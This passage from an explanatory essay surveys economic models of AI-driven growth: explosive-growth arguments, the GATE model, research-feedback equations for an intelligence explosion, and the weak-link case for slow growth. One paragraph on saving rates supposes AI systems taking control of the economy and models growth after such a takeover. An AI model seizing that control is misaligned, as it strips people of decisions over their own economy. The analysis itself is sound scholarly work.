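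Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would give up enormous wealth and perhaps military power. They compare it to England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The comparison shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it's weaker evidence about whether governments could restrict its use at home, for example by requiring a human doctor or judge.

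They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their confidence comes partly from models in which AI also speeds up research, and from a calculation that even partial automation could raise output several-fold.

### Inputs that nobody can build

Land and sunlight don't increase with investment. In the economy with a fixed input that Trammell and Korinek describe, long-run growth is a multiple of the rate of technological progress. To derive that multiple, let a be the share of income that goes to reproducible inputs, meaning machines and AI workers, and 1 − a the share that goes to the fixed input, which they call land for short. In the long run, reproducible inputs grow at the same rate as output, g, because a steady fraction of output pays for them. They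 contribute a × g to growth, technological progress contributes its own rate, p, and land contributes nothing:

g = p + a × g, so g = p / (1 − a)

One sentence in the paper swaps the names of the two shares, but the formula is right. It adds up the output gains from successive rounds of investment. When a technology raises output by 1 percent, the economy can buy 1 percent more machines. Those machines raise output by another *a* percent, which buys still more machines. If *a* is 0.33, about capital's share today, the later rounds soon shrink and together add only half as much as the first. If *a* is 0.95, each round is nearly as large as the one before, and the total is 20 times the first.

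| Share of income going to fixed inputs | Long-run growth if technology improves by 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 67% (people are still a fixed input) | 1.5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |

At the bottom of the table, the growth rate becomes extremely sensitive to the share of fixed inputs. Nobody can forecast that share to within three percentage points, and an error of that size, which hardly matters today, would be the difference between 20 percent and 50 percent growth in an economy run by machines.

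The formula also assumes that land's share of income stays constant. If machines are a poor substitute for land, land's share rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is close. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, with no noticeable upward trend, and human energy use is less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu add that only about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up, and conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold without using land or energy more efficiently. Output growing at 30 percent a year would increase a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so these limits could end explosive growth within a generation, though they wouldn't prevent it from starting.

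Supplies of power and chips could tighten much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing for AI can keep growing on trend until 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

The long-run formula doesn't show how soon growth reaches its final rate. Suppose land earns 5 percent of income, technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy saves 20 percent of output and machines lose 6 percent of their value annually. If a dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, growth starts at 2.9 percent and takes about 90 years to reach 10 percent. If a dollar of machines produces $1.50, as it would if AI workers cost $15,000 each, growth starts at about 24 percent and slowly falls towards 20 percent. The cost of AI workers therefore matters more for growth this century than land's exact share of income.

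Trammell and Korinek also argue that if machines can be built to do all human work, full automation will come eventually, even if the machines never get cheaper, because rising wages will make them worth buying. In the US figures above, one more worker adds about $78,000 a year to output and ordinary capital earns about 8.6 percent, so a machine that fully replaced a worker and lasted as long as ordinary capital would be worth buying at up to about $900,000. But at that price, an economy saving 20 percent of its output would grow by only 1.7 percent a year before depreciation, so firms could be replacing people with machines long before machines made growth rapid.

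Fast growth doesn't require machines to replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines can build more machines by themselves, but making consumer goods still takes people. If the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year and capital earns a third of the income from making consumer goods, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and workers in that industry keep the other two-thirds of its income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because the result holds only under an exact assumption about how machines and people combine.

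### GATE: how much would it pay to invest?

The models above start with AI that can already do all human work. *GATE* also covers the transition. It has three modules, which form a loop:

1. **AI development.** Investment pays for chips, better chip designs and better software. Together these determine *effective compute*, the amount of computation available, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better designs improve only new ones.
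2. **Automation.** Some effective compute goes into training larger AI models, which can do more kinds of task. The rest runs them, and so determines how many AI workers do each task.
3. **The wider economy.** AI workers, people and other capital produce output. Part of it goes to consumption, and the rest pays for the next round of investment.

A hypothetical planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. On the default settings, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start of 2025, and full automation needs about 60 billion times the effective compute of the largest training run at that date. The first five or so tenfold increases in effective compute automate no further tasks, and each one after that lets AI do about another 15 percent. Using more compute to run a model can make up for training it with up to 300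 times less compute.

The default forecast of 30 percent growth depends partly on very high investment. According to Epoch AI, the planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, more than a fifth of world output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. The investment is so large because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce at least that much value. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* similarly reports that investment in computing hardware may pass 10 percent of world output, about fifty times its level at the time.

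Epoch AI suggests that the world may be investing far too little in AI. An equally natural reading is that investors don't believe the model's assumptions about what computation will achieve. The model's planner knows in advance how much computation full automation requires, unlike real investors. Even with an optional setting that adds uncertainty about how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, the planner still reinvests more than a fifth of output in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*. Another option makes the planner underestimate what research achieves, to reflect that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research.

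Users can change dozens of parameters. The next table shows the direct effects of changing three of them, calculated from the model's equations with the planner's choices held fixed.

| Parameter | Direct effect | Low end of range | Default | High end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed for full automation (10^33, 10^36.5 or 10^41 operations) | Compute at which AI starts to take on new tasks | 10^29 | 10^30.6 | 10^32.6 |
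| How easily one task replaces another (elasticity of 0.17, 0.61 or 0.83) | Extra output from unlimited AI labour on a third of tasks | 5% | 50% | 270% |
| How steeply costs rise when chip production expands (exponent of 3, 4 or 5) | Cost of doubling the stock of chips in one year, compared with the normal price | 6 times | 16 times | 46 times |

The first parameter mostly affects timing. At recent rates, training compute grows tenfold about five times a decade, so the range in the first row shifts the start of further automation by about seven years. The second parameter affects how much automation is worth and makes the largest difference to output. Much of the case for slow growth depends on it.

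The third row addresses the objection that models of rapid growth ignore how hard it is to expand production. The default costs of expansion are already high, and growth still reaches 30 percent. The model also includes energy, as a ceiling on total computation. The lowest ceiling a user can set is equivalent to running very efficient future chips on all the energy people use today. Even that would support more than 80 billion AI workers on the hardest tasks, although it would leave no energy for anything else. The default share of income for fixed inputs such as land, however, is zero, so a user who thinks land will limit growth has to raise it.

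In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the separate treatment of chips and software, which he had not seen in earlier economic models. He mainly disagreed with the idea of accumulating "digital workers". Algorithms and chips accumulate, but an AI worker is a program that someone switches on for a job and off afterwards. This correction is useful because it makes clear that an economy buying AI labour is buying equipment that wears out in a few years.

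Golub's most serious criticism was that the second parameter in the table stays fixed throughout a simulation. AI that at first makes experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work for them might later manage or replace them. He thought many of the model's broad conclusions could change if this parameter varied over time. He also asked what would happen if software progress levelled off, and wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment.

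GATE leaves out progress in technology other than AI, including any that AI might bring about, so it may understate growth. But it ignores shortages of training data and treats physical work like any other task, both of which could make automation look too easy. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the results are not its forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

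### Who decides how much to save

In all these models, rapid growth requires people to keep reinvesting. Automation might raise saving by moving income from wage earners to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income. It might also lower saving, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Trammell and Korinek note that the effect depends on who the owners are. If retired people hold most of the capital, they might prefer to spend it.

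If AI systems took control of the economy, people would no longer decide how much output to reinvest. Growiec and Prettner consider this case, and vary growth after a takeover from 5 to 40 percent a year, depending on the AI's saving rate. With AI workers that cost $15,000 each and 30 percent depreciation, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives growth of 5 percent if the AI saves 23 percent of output, and 40 percent if it saves 46 percent. A takeover therefore wouldn't necessarily make growth explosive. An AI with some other use for the output might reinvest no more than people do now, and one that tried to reinvest everything would soon be unable to build chip factories fast enough to use its savings.

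## The case for accelerating growth: AI improves AI

An economy that buys AI workers with its savings can grow only as fast as it can build chips. Better software gets around that limit by letting existing chips do more work. If AI systems also write the better software, each improvement enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one, and the growth rate might rise. Theorists are less sure of this than of the gains from automating production. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would bring rapid growth sooner, but might not cause it alone. Whether it would depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

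### The research equation

Most models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the *returns to effort*. With 1 percent more effort, software improves about λ percent faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each 1 percent improvement in software lowers the growth rate that the same effort achieves by about β percent. If both exponents are 1, a team that has doubled the quality of its software must double in size to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

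As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so a team of fixed size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. Growth stays steady only if research effort keeps growing. In the long run, software quality then grows λ/β times as fast as effort, a ratio researchers call r.

Full automation changes what determines E. If better software halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so effort is proportional to A. With c as a constant, the equation becomes:

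growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. It stays constant if λ and β are equal and falls if λ is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at an elasticity of 1. With automated research, that elasticity is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β, so the two conditions agree.

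World population growth is a rough precedent for an AI feedback loop. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists successive population doublings that took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more ideas about farming, so output more than doubled when the population did. The acceleration has since stopped because richer families chose to have fewer children, not because ideas ran out, and extra output no longer led to extra people. An AI feedback loop could similarly break if companies spent the gains from better software on serving customers instead of on research.

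### How many doublings a tenfold speed-up takes

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the values in this equation. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a gap of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this takes about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

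The same calculation for other gaps gives very different results:

| Gap (λ − β) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until growth is ten times as fast | Total improvement in software | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 33.2 | 10 billion times | 60 months |
| 0.2 | 87% | 16.6 | 100,000 times | 31 months |
| 0.39 | 76% | 8.5 | 370 times | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 66% | 5.5 | 46 times | 12 months |

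The improvement column matters more than the time column, because software can't improve forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a model in which returns to research worsen as software approaches its limits. Suppose software can get 1,000 times better and the limit has no effect until then. With a gap of 0.39, growth would peak at about 15 times its starting rate, but with a gap of 0.1 it would only double. A small positive gap is enough in principle for growth to accelerate, but it may accelerate very little.

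The starting pace is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold saving since GPT-2, which implies a doubling about every nine months and would stretch the 17 months to 34. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues leave out any jump in research effort when research is automated. They estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. They also leave out limits on data and on the computation needed for experiments, which could slow those researchers.

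Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a paper on the mathematics of self-improvement, follows the usual convention that λ is at most 1. Keeping r at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 reduces the gap to 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 12 doublings and 23 months. With a λ of 0.5, the gap is 0.14 and the speed-up takes about 24 doublings and 44 months. Past growth rates of software and research effort are better evidence on r than on λ and β separately, so they are better evidence on whether progress would accelerate than on how sharply.

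The case for acceleration also depends heavily on the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to software quality. This is reasonable when better software means cheaper copies of the same AI researcher. When it means a more capable researcher, nobody knows how much research effort should rise. Chan and colleagues point out that one genius may be irreplaceable by any number of mediocre researchers, in which case effort could grow faster than software quality. It could also grow more slowly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes a factor for how much of a gain survives testing, review and deployment. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, acceleration disappears if a 1 percent improvement in software raises research effort by less than 0.72 percent.

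The initial self-improvement rate can affect the AI share of output as much as the gap does. The two-part model's base case holds this rate at 0.10. If the rate instead follows the research equation with a gap of 0.39, it rises to only 0.16 after ten years, and the AI share is 28 percent, compared with 23 percent in the base case. After twenty years, the rate is 0.45 and the share is 95 percent, compared with 75 percent. Software efficiency is growing far faster than 10 percent a year, but doubling efficiency doesn't double the value of what AI produces, and the research equation doesn't show how to convert efficiency gains into gains in value.

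### Research sectors that help each other

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops: AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, and AI with robots builds more chips. It gives rough probabilities of 50, 65 and 80 percent, respectively, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself if nobody tried to slow it down. The loops' r values add up, so loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can do so together. Forethought puts the chance for all three combined at about 90 percent. These probabilities are judgments by people who favour the argument.

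Davidson and colleagues build a full economic model of this idea. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, which they call the technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research and more chips, which they call the economic feedback loop. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, restates this condition as a requirement that a dollar spent on running AI eventually return more than a dollar of output.

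A simplified version shows how the loops combine. Suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent, and AI does a fraction f of the tasks in each sector. Effort in software research rises by f percent, so software eventually gets f × r percent better. Chip designs improve in the same way, with their own f and r. In production, output eventually rises by f percent, and an economy that spends a steady share of output on chips buys f percent more of them. All three gains increase the amount of AI labour:

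combined strength = (f × r for software) + (f × r for chip design) + (f for production)

If the total is above 1, the original 1 percent has produced more than another 1 percent, and growth accelerates. Forethought cites estimates for r of about 1.2 for software and 5 for chip technology. If AI does the same fraction f of tasks everywhere, the total is 7.2 × f, which passes 1 when AI does 14 percent of tasks. Davidson and colleagues get a similar threshold, 13 percent, from their fuller model.

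Most of the 7.2 comes from chips, a field in which research has been unusually productive. In the fuller model, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Growth in the model also rises sharply near the threshold. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another 5 percentage points removes any limit on it. This happens because the effects of successive rounds add up, which is also why growth is so sensitive to land's share of income.

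In their best-known result, Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. They calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In their column, they cite two such trends. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computation needed to train a model of given quality has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. In the simplified version, this economy has a combined strength of 1.2 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 1.5. The 5 percent of tasks in other sectors contributes 0.30, so growth would accelerate even if r for software were only slightly above 0.70. Modest automation outside software therefore makes the result much less sensitive to the disputed estimates of software's feedback.

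The model can also predict waits much longer than six years. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the same point. In the single-sector equation, the wait is 1 divided by the product of the gap and the starting growth rate. With a starting rate of 10 percent a year, the singularity is 26 years away if the gap is 0.39 and 200 years away if it is 0.05. Depreciation can also lengthen the wait, but it doesn't move the threshold, because it subtracts a fixed percentage from a growth rate that keeps rising.

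The result could disappear under a different assumption about tasks. The simulation and the 13 percent threshold both rely on a formula in which plentiful AI labour on some tasks can always make up for scarce human labour on the rest. If the tasks left to people limit total output, extra AI labour adds less and less, and growth trails off. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates this limit for research. If tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, automating 90 percent of them multiplies research capacity by at most 100, however many chips there are. Automating 99 percent raises the limit to 10,000. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The six-year date was calculated without bottlenecks, so it can't show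 whether automation would be that fast.

Feedback can also run between companies. In Burtsev's model, an improvement at one lab raises productivity at others through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. If a 1 percent gain at either of two labs leads to a further gain of 0.7 percent at that lab and 0.4 percent at the other, neither lab can accelerate alone, but their combined feedback strength is 1.1, which is enough for acceleration. Estimates based on a single company could miss this effect, and could also credit the company with improvements it copied.

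These papers overlap in authors and method, so their agreement is weaker support than the same number of independent papers would give. Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, and Anton Korinek co-wrote both the network model and the paper by Chan and colleagues. All the papers use versions of Jones's equation, which economists have tested mostly on growth of a few percent a year. Burtsev derived a closely related threshold from the theory of systems with delays, so the algebra is better supported than the numbers that go into it.

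### What infinite output in finite time can mean

When λ is greater than β, the solution of the research equation is a hyperbola, so software quality grows without limit as it approaches a definite date, called a *singularity*. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the growth rate is ten times its starting value after 17 months, a hundred times after just under 19 months, and becomes infinite at 19 months.

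The equation can be useful even if growth never becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares it with exponential growth, which describes the early spread of many things well even though none of them can spread forever. A hyperbola could likewise fit AI progress over a large range of capabilities and then fail near a limit. Something missing from the model must then take over by the date of the singularity. In the example, whether this happens at ten or a hundred times the starting growth rate changes the timing by less than two months, but software improves by a factor of about 370 in the first case and 130,000 in the second. The equation can therefore suggest when an explosion would happen, but it gives almost no information about how far it would go.

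Some measures can become infinite even when the underlying improvement is modest. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine is perfectly reliable, even though the percentage of tasks it completes has only risen to 100. Similarly, AI with unlimited software efficiency might still be unable to do well at work whose quality is hard to judge, since much recent progress relied on training with answers that a computer can check.

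A singularity in output, by contrast, always means that the model is missing a limit, even when the mathematics is sound, which hasn't always been easy to establish. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) published a new proof to replace a faulty one in his 2019 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. Trammell had found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro then wrote a simpler one.

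### Each round of improvement takes time

In the research equation, an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, a lab has to test the improvement, train a model with it and start using that model. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, and argues that most recent models neglect it. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite gain, however large, so software can't become infinitely good by any date.

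An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the effect of a minimum doubling time. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but after that speed doubles every three months. Growth stops accelerating and becomes exponential, at a rate of sixteenfold a year.

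Ord considers a path like this plausible for AI. Progress would at first be exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI took over the work and shortened each round, progress would become faster than exponential. Once rounds could get no shorter, it would be exponential again, at a much faster rate than at the start, and it would level off as software neared its limits.

The fast exponential requires each round to improve software by the same percentage, which a minimum time per round doesn't guarantee. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds a fixed deployment delay to the research equation and finds that growth no longer reaches a singularity but still accelerates. Eventually the logarithm of software quality grows by a factor of r with each delay. With an r of 1.39, software that had improved 1,000-fold would have improved about 14,000-fold one delay later.

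A delay can still slow the early stages a great deal. If improvements reach the AI researchers three months late, software is improving about twice as fast after 17 months as at the start, not ten times as fast. This assumes Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, the same starting pace and steady progress beforehand. The tenfold speed-up takes a little over three years, by which time software has improved by a factor of tens of millions. Software might well reach its limits before then. Adding chips or researchers can't fully make up for the delay. Burtsev shows that, with r above 1 and a fixed delay, the pace of progress can grow by at most a factor of r in each delay period, however much research a lab does.

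Three months is realistic for one important part of the loop, since Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take that long or longer. Labs may avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far this could go. Ord says a loop can take anywhere from seconds, for rewriting the software tools around a model, to decades, for inventing a successor to today's chipmaking machines. He expects the quickest loops to run out of gains soon, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Rounds could also get longer, since *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that checking improvements may take more resources over time.

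The gain in each round might also stop growing. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work at once. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each change before they know what to try next. Some of this waiting is in the computation itself. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that certain problems require steps that depend on earlier steps, so running more processors in parallel can't solve them faster.

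Better tools can raise Trammell's limit. A good simulator would let engineers test many factory layouts at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets a project use more of them. If such tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate only once.

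Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can share their complete notes and start with identical training, so replacing people with AI could raise the limit considerably in one jump. But nobody has measured how fast the limit would rise after that, and we can't infer it from a high r in past data, because past research rarely had more workers than it could use.

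Growth that settles into a fast exponential could still be extremely disruptive. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast but never sped it up further, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

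## The case for slow growth: hard tasks limit the whole

The fastest forecasts assume that plentiful AI labour can make up for whatever stays scarce. Many economists who expect slow growth doubt this, though they can still accept nearly everything AI researchers say about AI. Charles Jones, who introduced the research equation, is one of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of our lifetime but expects its effect on growth to build up over decades.

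He argues that producing almost anything takes many different tasks, and the worst-performing task holds back the rest. In 1986 a rubber seal stiffened in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly every other part worked. Economists call a task a *weak link* when it is necessary for output and hard to improve. Making 17 links of a 20-link chain infinitely strong may do little to strengthen the chain, because the other three can still break.

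Computing is the usual example. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Income per person still grew at its usual rate of about 2 percent a year. Jones suggests that electricity, engines and computers may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next invention to do so. This record is weak evidence about a technology that could eventually do every kind of work, because no such technology has existed before.

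### Why plentiful goods lose value

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If AI-made goods become 1 percent cheaper relative to other goods, people buy σ percent more of them relative to other goods. Turning this around, and leaving out constants:

relative price = (relative quantity)^(−1/σ)

relative value = relative price × relative quantity = (relative quantity)^(1 − 1/σ)

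If σ is 0.5 and AI produces ten times as much of a fixed set of goods relative to everything else, the relative price of those goods falls to a hundredth of what it was, and their relative total value falls to a tenth. A hospital that can get ten times as much paperwork done for the same money doesn't want ten times as much, so it spends most of the savings on nurses, and paperwork becomes a smaller part of its budget.

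This changes the results of the two-part model drastically. The base case holds relative prices fixed, which amounts to an infinite elasticity. Its AI output happens to grow tenfold relative to other output in ten years, so the same tenfold rise can be priced at other elasticities:

| Elasticity of substitution | Relative price of AI output after ten years | AI share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
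| Infinite (base case) | 100% of its starting level | 23% |
| 2 | 32% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The outcomes in the bottom rows couldn't happen, since owners would stop buying servers long before the price of the servers' output fell that far. With a low elasticity and a fixed set of tasks, AI output wouldn't grow tenfold.

Spending on computers partly fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that computers' share of US private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. They take this as a sign of an elasticity below one. But the fall is surprisingly small. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no new uses for computers, even a hundredfold rise in computing relative to other output since 2000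 would have cut the share to about 0.04 percent. People must have kept finding new uses for computers nearly as fast as the old uses got cheaper. The data also predate most spending on AI data centres.

### New tasks against falling prices

Aghion and colleagues model this contest between cheaper goods and new uses. In their economy, machines do a fraction b of all tasks and people do the rest. Treating AI capital as the machines, and everything else as the people, the ratio of AI output to other output by value is:

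[b / (1 − b)]^(1/σ) × (AI capital / other inputs)^(1 − 1/σ)

If σ is 0.5, the first exponent is 2 and the second is −1. More AI capital on the same tasks lowers AI's share of output, as before, but extending AI to new tasks raises it. Suppose AI starts with 10 percent of tasks and a 2.9 percent share of output, and AI capital then grows tenfold relative to other inputs. If AI still does 10 percent of tasks, its share falls to 0.3 percent. AI would have to do 26 percent of tasks to keep its original share, and 53 percent to get the 23 percent share of the base case.

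Aghion and colleagues say nobody knows enough about automation to predict which force will be stronger, but they work through a case in which the two balance. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows exponentially, and the share of income going to machines rises from zero and levels off at about a third. People still earn about two-thirds of the income, even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero, because the tasks they still do are the scarce ones.

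The long-run growth rate in this case is the yearly rate of automation divided by 1 − σ. If the elasticity σ is 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year produces growth of 2 percent. Growth exceeds the automation rate because automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour. This could explain why growth has not sped up over the past 150 years despite continuous automation.

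### What unlimited AI would add

An extreme case gives a sense of how tightly weak links can bind. Suppose AI makes some group of tasks free and unlimited. Let s be the share of output, by value, that those tasks account for today. If nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by:

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite software would raise output by about 2 percent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third of output, and with Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, an infinite amount of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

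"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition, though. It means the people and equipment that used to do the cognitive work don't produce anything else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and the gains would be far larger:

| Tasks that become free | Gain at σ = 0.3, displaced inputs idle | Gain at σ = 0.3, displaced inputs move | Gain at σ = 0.5, displaced inputs idle | Gain at σ = 0.5, displaced inputs move |
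|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of output (software) | 0.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| One-third of output | 19% | 78% | 50% | 125% |
| Half of output | 35% | 169% | 100% | 300% |

The actual gain lies between these columns, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight and might never be a good one. Spread over 20 years, a gain of 19 percent adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and a gain of 78 percent adds about 2.9. So the number of displaced workers who find useful jobs matters about as much as the disputed elasticity.

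Conversable Economist gives another version of the calculation from Jones's recent journal article, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure if the elasticity is 0.2 and the displaced inputs stay idle. The main point of the slow-growth case is that all these gains are finite, and most would arrive over decades.

### Seventy years of automation

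Jones and Tonetti test these ideas against US data by estimating how much of the growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, came from automation. They use official figures for private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017.

In their model, a firm switches a task from a person to a machine when the two cost the same. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the person doesn't. They express this as:

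TFP growth = baseline improvement + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement at a given task with other sources of productivity, such as better products. For private business, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The productivity of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Dividing by 1 − σ, or 0.7, gives a contribution of 2.4 percent, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent.
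3. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, or 1.3 points more than the baseline. Dividing by capital's average share of income, 0.35, gives a gap between machine and human improvement of about 3.6 points a year before rounding.

The 3.6-point gap is a minimum if firms tend to automate the tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti think they do, because tasks that people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector they study. They also estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth, even if machines had improved as fast as they did.

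Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate automation because no statistical agency records which tasks firms have automated. They had it list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one by each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The lists include only tasks that existed in 1950, so fixing a computer counts as a new way of doing an old task.

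The size of the gap depends on the elasticity, and even more on ChatGPT's answers:

| Sector | Gap in points a year (σ = 0.3) | If σ = 0.1 | If σ = 0.5 | If automation was half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 3.6 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Computers | 9.5 | 6.9 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Retail trade | 8.5 | 6.5 | 12.1 | 2.2 |
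| Software | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.3 | −1.0 |

If ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap for private business falls to almost zero, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the weak link in their results in a January 2026 draft, which put the gap at 5 points or more. The 3-point finding is the best measurement available, but it shouldn't be relied on heavily until somebody checks the task lists by hand.

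The elasticity has better support. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Those estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. But all of them are based on past machines, so they provide little evidence about machines that can learn a new job.

### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti then use these results to project growth. In their model, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, which also becomes more automated. They run the model with two sets of inputs.

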